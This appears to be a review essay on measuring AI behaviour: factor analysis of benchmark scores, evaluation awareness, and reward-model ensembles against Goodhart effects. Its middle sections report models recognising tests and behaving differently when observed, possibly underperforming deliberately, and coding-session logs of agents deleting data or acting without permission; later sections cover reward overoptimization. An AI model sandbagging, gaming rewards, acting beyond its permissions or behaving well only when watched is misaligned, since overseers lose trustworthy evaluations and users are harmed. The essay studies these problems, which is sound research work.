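In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) used factor analysis to look for the abilities behind the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor (R² = .47), and Kearns concluded that it mainly reflected model size.

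Kearns's alternative lets size influence each of five capabilities. It also relates scores to capability with an S-shaped curve, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and even a very weak model gets some answers right by guessing. Two large factors then replaced the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But a version with the curve but no size term produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to explain most of the change. Size also explains only some of the agreement between subtasks. Their average rank correlation fell from .64 to .48 when Kearns removed the effect of size.

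The new model also predicted scores on subtasks left out of the analysis somewhat better than a rival method did, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .64). The 4,395 AI models came from only 64 architectures, so they amount to far fewer independent cases. None of the subtasks tested safety. All of them were multiple choice, so the data cannot separate an ability from the format used to test it, which Desai and colleagues could partly do.

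In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a matrix in which the methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or assigning the model a persona. The traits are the model's position on an issue, the range of views it can express and the stability of its answers. They represent each answer as a point in a space and define nine metrics from the distances between points. For example, they measure instability under paraphrase as the average distance of the answers from their centre.

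They have not filled in this matrix with data, and they exclude logic, arithmetic and code, where a tiny change in the text can reverse the meaning. The matrix differs from Campbell and Fiske's because its cells hold metrics for one model, not correlations across many models. Campbell and Fiske would have counted agreement between paraphrases as closer to reliability than validity, because paraphrases are such similar methods. The proposal could still help find models whose answers depend heavily on wording.

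### Tests that models recognise

A matrix can miss a fault that all its tests share, however many formats it includes. Suppose that two models refuse 95% of harmful requests in every test, but one of them refuses only 70% in ordinary use. The tests would agree, and adding more such tests would not reveal the difference. If being tested improves some models' behavior more than others', that difference could even look like a safety trait, just as leaked answers could look like mechanical knowledge.

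Models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use, drawn from chats and coding sessions. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session ranged from .76 to .89, where guessing would give .5. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

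There is evidence that models not only recognise tests when asked, but also think about being tested unprompted and act on it. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), that model often understood the precise purpose of such tests. Anthropic reported that explicit remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

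Several groups have also changed the internal activity that represents test awareness in a model, and found that its safety-related behaviour changed too. This is better evidence that test awareness affects behaviour than remarks alone, which a model may make without acting on them. The effect can vary in direction, since a model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it treats simulated actions as having no consequences. On a capability test, it may deliberately underperform.

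Webb and colleagues would call such a test a reactive measure. AI researchers seem to have reached the idea through the Hawthorne effect instead, in which people change their behaviour because they know that someone is studying them. Abdelnabi and Salem used the term in the title of a 2025 paper on reasoning models, and *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) cites a trial and a review of the effect in people. These researchers do not appear to have made the connection to unobtrusive measures.

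Measures of test recognition also have method variance. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real sessions, which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in the ratings. All the judges rated Claude's sessions the most like real use. Questions that drew out one model's awareness well could work barely better than chance on another, so a low score may only mean that the researcher asked the wrong question.

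### Records of ordinary use

Records of ordinary use could help measure how AI models behave, much as worn floor tiles showed which museum exhibits drew the most visitors. The transcripts that Li and colleagues collected include logs of real coding sessions, some of which show an AI agent deleting data or acting without permission. They used the logs to study whether models recognize tests, but a researcher could also count the deletions and unauthorized actions per thousand sessions and enter the rate in a matrix.

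This measure would have different faults from a benchmark's. People who share their logs may not be typical users, and they may give harder or riskier jobs to the models they trust most. Serious incidents may be too rare for a reliable comparison of models, and a developer can count them only after releasing the model.

Williams and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that avoids the wait. As Li and colleagues describe it, the researcher takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has a different model write a new one. The request then comes from a real user rather than a test designer, but the user was responding to the original model's earlier replies, which remain in the conversation. When Li and colleagues replaced between one and nine of the final messages, the original model's identity still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance in how test-like the conversations seemed.

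Replayed conversations could still be the most useful column to add to a safety matrix. If several refusal benchmarks agreed with one another but not with refusals in replayed conversations, the benchmarks would probably share a fault. None of these studies makes that comparison. It would need to include refusal rates as well as correlations. If every model behaved better by the same amount when tested, the benchmarks would rank the models in the same order as the replayed conversations, but all the benchmark scores would be too high.

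## Training and selecting models on several measures

Campbell assumed that several imperfect measures would remain more reliable than a single one when decisions depend on them. Later writers on metrics also recommend using several measures, though they seem to have reached that conclusion in other ways.

### Who recommends several metrics

David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects, calls using several measures "diversification" in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018). He argues that adding a metric can help even if it tracks the goal less well than the first. Different metrics usually reward different behaviour, so gaming one tends to lower the score on another. A metric also draws effort away from whatever it leaves out. If a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, art doesn't count towards it. Adding even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons,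 gives the school a reason to keep those lessons.

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, a later version of the paper, Manheim (2023) warns that extra metrics may not help if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, testing pupils in more subjects does not stop them from cheating. The designer also has to work out how people could game each new metric, and a complicated system can both confuse the people it measures and make it hard for the designer to see how they are gaming it.

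*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends that developers use a "slate of metrics" without combining them into one score. It also recommends using qualitative accounts and giving the people affected a say. Its claim that a slate reduces gaming relies on a 2009 *Harvard Business Review* article by Likierman. One of the article's examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. This example does not show that the change reduced gaming.

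Neither recommendation comes directly from Campbell's work on measurement. Manheim cites him only for the corruption of indicators, and cites a 1980 work by M. Q. Patton for the idea that several measures can "triangulate" a goal. Thomas and Uminsky do not cite Campbell. He may have influenced both recommendations indirectly, since Denzin writes in *Triangulation* that the idea entered social science with Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper. But neither recommendation includes anything like that paper's matrix, which would let a developer check whether the chosen metrics have different faults.

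Using several metrics also makes the results harder to act on. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) warns that metrics for the same risk can conflict and that people without expertise find them difficult to interpret. A researcher can investigate a conflict, but a training algorithm usually needs a single number, so someone has to decide how to combine the scores.

### How much selection gains

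Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest average score on *k* measures. True quality varies among the versions with a variance of 1. Each measure adds an error, also with a variance of 1, and any two errors correlate at ρ, so by the earlier formula the error variance of the average is

*v* = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*.

If everything follows a normal distribution, the expected true quality of the winner is

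2.51 / √(1 + *v*).

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between the average score and true quality is 1/√(1 + *v*).

| Measures averaged | Error variance | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.77 |
| Four, independent errors | .25 | 2.24 |
| Four, errors correlated at .5 | .625 | 1.97 |
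| Any number, errors correlated at .5 | above .5 | below 2.05 |
| One perfect measure | 0 | 2.51 |

Four independent measures close nearly two thirds of the gap between one noisy measure and a perfect one. When the measures' errors correlate at .5, even an unlimited number of measures does only as well as two independent ones.

### When a model can inflate a score

In that example, the errors exist before selection starts, and selection does not change them. Suppose instead that one version's score on one of the four independent measures can be inflated by any amount, perhaps because the answers were in its training data. Among versions without inflated scores, the winning average is about 2.8. A version of average quality can reach that if its score on the one measure is inflated by about 11 points, since the average rises by a quarter of any increase.

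Ranking the versions by their lowest score prevents this. However much one score rises, the minimum can't exceed the lowest of the other three, and for a version of given quality the trick raises the expected minimum by only about .18. But the minimum is noisier than the average. If no version has an inflated score, ranking by the minimum gives a winner with an expected quality of about 2.1, compared with 2.24 for the average. The minimum also doesn't protect against a trick that inflates all four scores at once.

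The median is a compromise. With five measures, it stays within the range of the honest scores if at most two are inflated, whereas the minimum never exceeds the lowest honest score even if four are inflated. Another rule subtracts a penalty from the average when the measures disagree. Researchers have tried all of these rules on reward models, which score answers during training.

### Ensembles of reward models

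In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models. In place of human raters, they used a much larger "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, to label the better answer in each pair, and trained the smaller models on these labels. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The five members of an ensemble were trained on the same data from the same pretrained model, and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples.

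Coste and colleagues compared the average, the minimum and a rule that subtracts λ times the variance of the five scores from their average. A small calculation shows how the last rule works. If four members agree and the fifth overrates an answer by *b*, then with λ = 0.5, the value they found worked best for selecting answers, the combined reward changes by

0.2*b* − 0.08*b*².

The answer can gain at most .125, at *b* = 1.25, and any error above 2.5 lowers its reward. But if all five members overrate the answer by *b*, they still agree, so there is no extra penalty and the reward rises by the full *b*.

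The ensembles were first used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With a single reward model, choosing from more answers eventually lowered the gold model's scores for the chosen ones. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance prevented this decline, but averaging did not when the labels included reversed ones. All three rules improved the final result over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

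Goodhart effects were harder to prevent in training than in selection. When Coste and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning to raise the combined reward, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model removed it. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

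Later work tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared model, which also reduced the decline. It stopped at three because earlier work had found no gain from four or five with a fixed amount of computation. The formula above also predicts little gain. With errors correlated at .5, going from three measures to five raises the winner's expected quality only from 1.94 to 1.98. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes ensembles that use the minimum and the variance penalty as the more effective methods.

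In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the gold model defined what a good answer was, so any bias in its preferences counted as quality and the experiment could not reveal it. This limitation matters because human raters may all overvalue long answers, and reward models trained on their choices can all learn the same mistake.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such mistakes using data annotated by people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting values and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries that were faithful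 to the source.

The 25 reward models performed similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to choose the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the dialogue task. On the Reddit task, reinforcement learning against one reward model also made the reward models agree less about the resulting summaries, particularly when the penalty for drifting was weak.

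Disagreement among reward models is useful because many of the errors a model learns to exploit are specific to one reward model, and the others can expose them. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some faults remained in every ensemble. Models trained for faithful summaries made them too short, and those trained for summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. In one case, all the reward models gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question.

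By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these ensembles repeat a single method, because their members share an architecture and a set of human preferences. The experiments show that repetition removes some errors, but they are a poor test of Campbell's recommendation, which would mean combining a reward model with a different kind of method, such as a program that checks the facts in a summary against its source.

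The two studies also disagree about the minimum. It worked well for Coste and colleagues, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior to the average, the median and the average minus the standard deviation. The example above suggests this might be because the minimum protects against a single badly inflated score but loses information when errors are mostly noise. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different data and models.

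Taking the minimum across an ensemble of reward models also requires their rewards to be on a comparable scale. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, and the probability it assigns to a preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to every reward for a given prompt therefore doesn't affect its training. But if one member's rewards run 5 points lower than the others', that member always supplies the minimum, and the ensemble acts as a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the rewards for each pair towards zero. The same problem is more obvious when a developer takes the minimum of a refusal rate and a quality rating, because the two are measured in different units.

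### Several language models as judges

Developers also ask language models to judge answers directly, and a panel of such judges is subject to the same arithmetic. If their errors correlate at ρ, a panel of *k* equally accurate judges is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = .5, five judges are worth about 1.7.

Agreement among the panel's judges can be misleading. Suppose again that true quality and each judge's error have a variance of 1. If two judges' errors correlate at ρ, their scores correlate at (1 + ρ)/2, which is .5 when the errors are independent and .75 when ρ is .5. Among equally accurate judges, the pair that agrees more is therefore the worse pair to combine, because its errors are more correlated. To estimate ρ, a developer has to compare the judges' errors, which requires some answers whose quality is known in another way.

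Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their results mainly with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might have shared the ensembles' errors. They added a second evaluator, PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. It compared each pair of answers in both orders, eight times per order, and they took the majority verdict. Reversing the order offsets any bias towards the first answer, and repetition reduces random variation. But if PaLM 2 is biased towards long answers, all 16 verdicts will tend to favour them.

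Judges from different developers may share fewer faults than repeated runs of one judge, but they could still have learned similar preferences from similar text. The scoring format may also matter, since Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models alike. For questions with checkable answers, replacing one judge with a program that checks them may therefore help more than adding another language model.

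### Ridgway's objection

V. F. Ridgway, whom Campbell cited in 1976, criticized the use of several measures as well as single ones. According to James R. Martin's summary of Ridgway's 1956 paper, he began with examples such as investigators who had a quota of eight cases a month and, towards the end of the month, picked quick, easy cases over more urgent ones. Many authors recommended using several measures to prevent this. The management writer Peter Drucker, for instance, had listed eight areas to measure, from market standing to public responsibility.

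Ridgway argued that using several measures leaves a manager to judge whether an improvement in one area is worth a decline in another. A composite score makes that judgment explicit by giving each measure a weight, and it removes the temptation to improve one measure by neglecting another. But a composite used by the US Air Force reportedly caused tension, low morale and antagonism between crews. Carattino's *Quantifying performance using multiple measurements* also cites Ridgway's point that the right weights can change over time and from place to place.

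As Martin describes them, these cases show that composite scores can do harm, but not that they do more harm than single measures. The harm to crew morale also does not apply to language models, which have no crew.

The difficulty of choosing weights does carry over to AI. Suppose one version of a model scores 90 for helpfulness and 40 for honesty, and another scores 65 for both. Both average 65. If helpfulness is the easier score to raise, training on the average will mostly raise helpfulness, possibly at the expense of honesty. Judging each version by its lower score favors the second, but only if 65 means about the same on both scales. Whoever chooses the rule has to decide how much honesty a gain in helpfulness is worth, and adding more measures means more such decisions.

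### Measures kept out of the target

A developer can avoid some of these decisions by leaving a measure out of the target and using it only to check the result. The held-out measure needs no weight, and training does not reward the model for inflating it.

The loss in quality from holding out a measure can be small. In the example with 100 versions and four independent measures, selecting on three and holding out the fourth lowers the winner's expected quality from 2.24 to 2.17. The winner's average on the three measures will be about 2.90, because selection favours lucky errors. Its score on the fourth is an unbiased estimate of its quality, so the expected score is 2.17. A single held-out score has a standard deviation of 1 around the true quality, which makes it too noisy to detect a gap of 0.7 reliably, though inflation of 11 points would be easy to detect.

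In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training older Claude models to misbehave less. One of their tests used fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on similar cases improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits. Judged by the test alone, this training would have looked successful, as the coaching in Texarkana might have. Training a model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas, which resembles the test less closely, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

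A held-out measure will miss the problem unless its faults differ from the target's. As Eisenstein and colleagues describe, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models in 2022 on separate portions of their preference data, using one to train a language model and the other to measure the result. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. The true gap may have been larger, because the two reward models came from base models pretrained on the same data. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, when one reward model chose answers, other reward models rated those answers higher if they shared its pretraining seed.

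Even a well-chosen held-out measure becomes less reliable if developers keep using its results to make decisions. If a developer tries 20 changes to a model, none of which has an effect, and keeps the version with the best held-out score, that score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations of the measure's error above the true value, although nobody trained on the measure. A longer test reduces this error but does not correct a systematic fault. For example, if the held-out judge gives higher scores to bulleted lists, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring versions will gradually select for lists. Developers may also read the failures and write new training examples to fix them, which indirectly makes the measure part of the target.

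According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway argued that people are likely to interpret even a measure introduced purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. Staff at an AI company who see an audit score every week will probably work to improve it, whatever its official purpose.

Manheim reaches a similar conclusion about secret metrics, which stop being secret as people infer from their rewards what the evaluator is looking for. He thinks they work best if the evaluator uses them once and then replaces them, as schools do with exam questions. For AI models, an outside evaluator could write new test cases for each release and tell the developer only whether the model passed. This gives the developer much less to aim at than a score for every question would, but also less help in finding out what went wrong.
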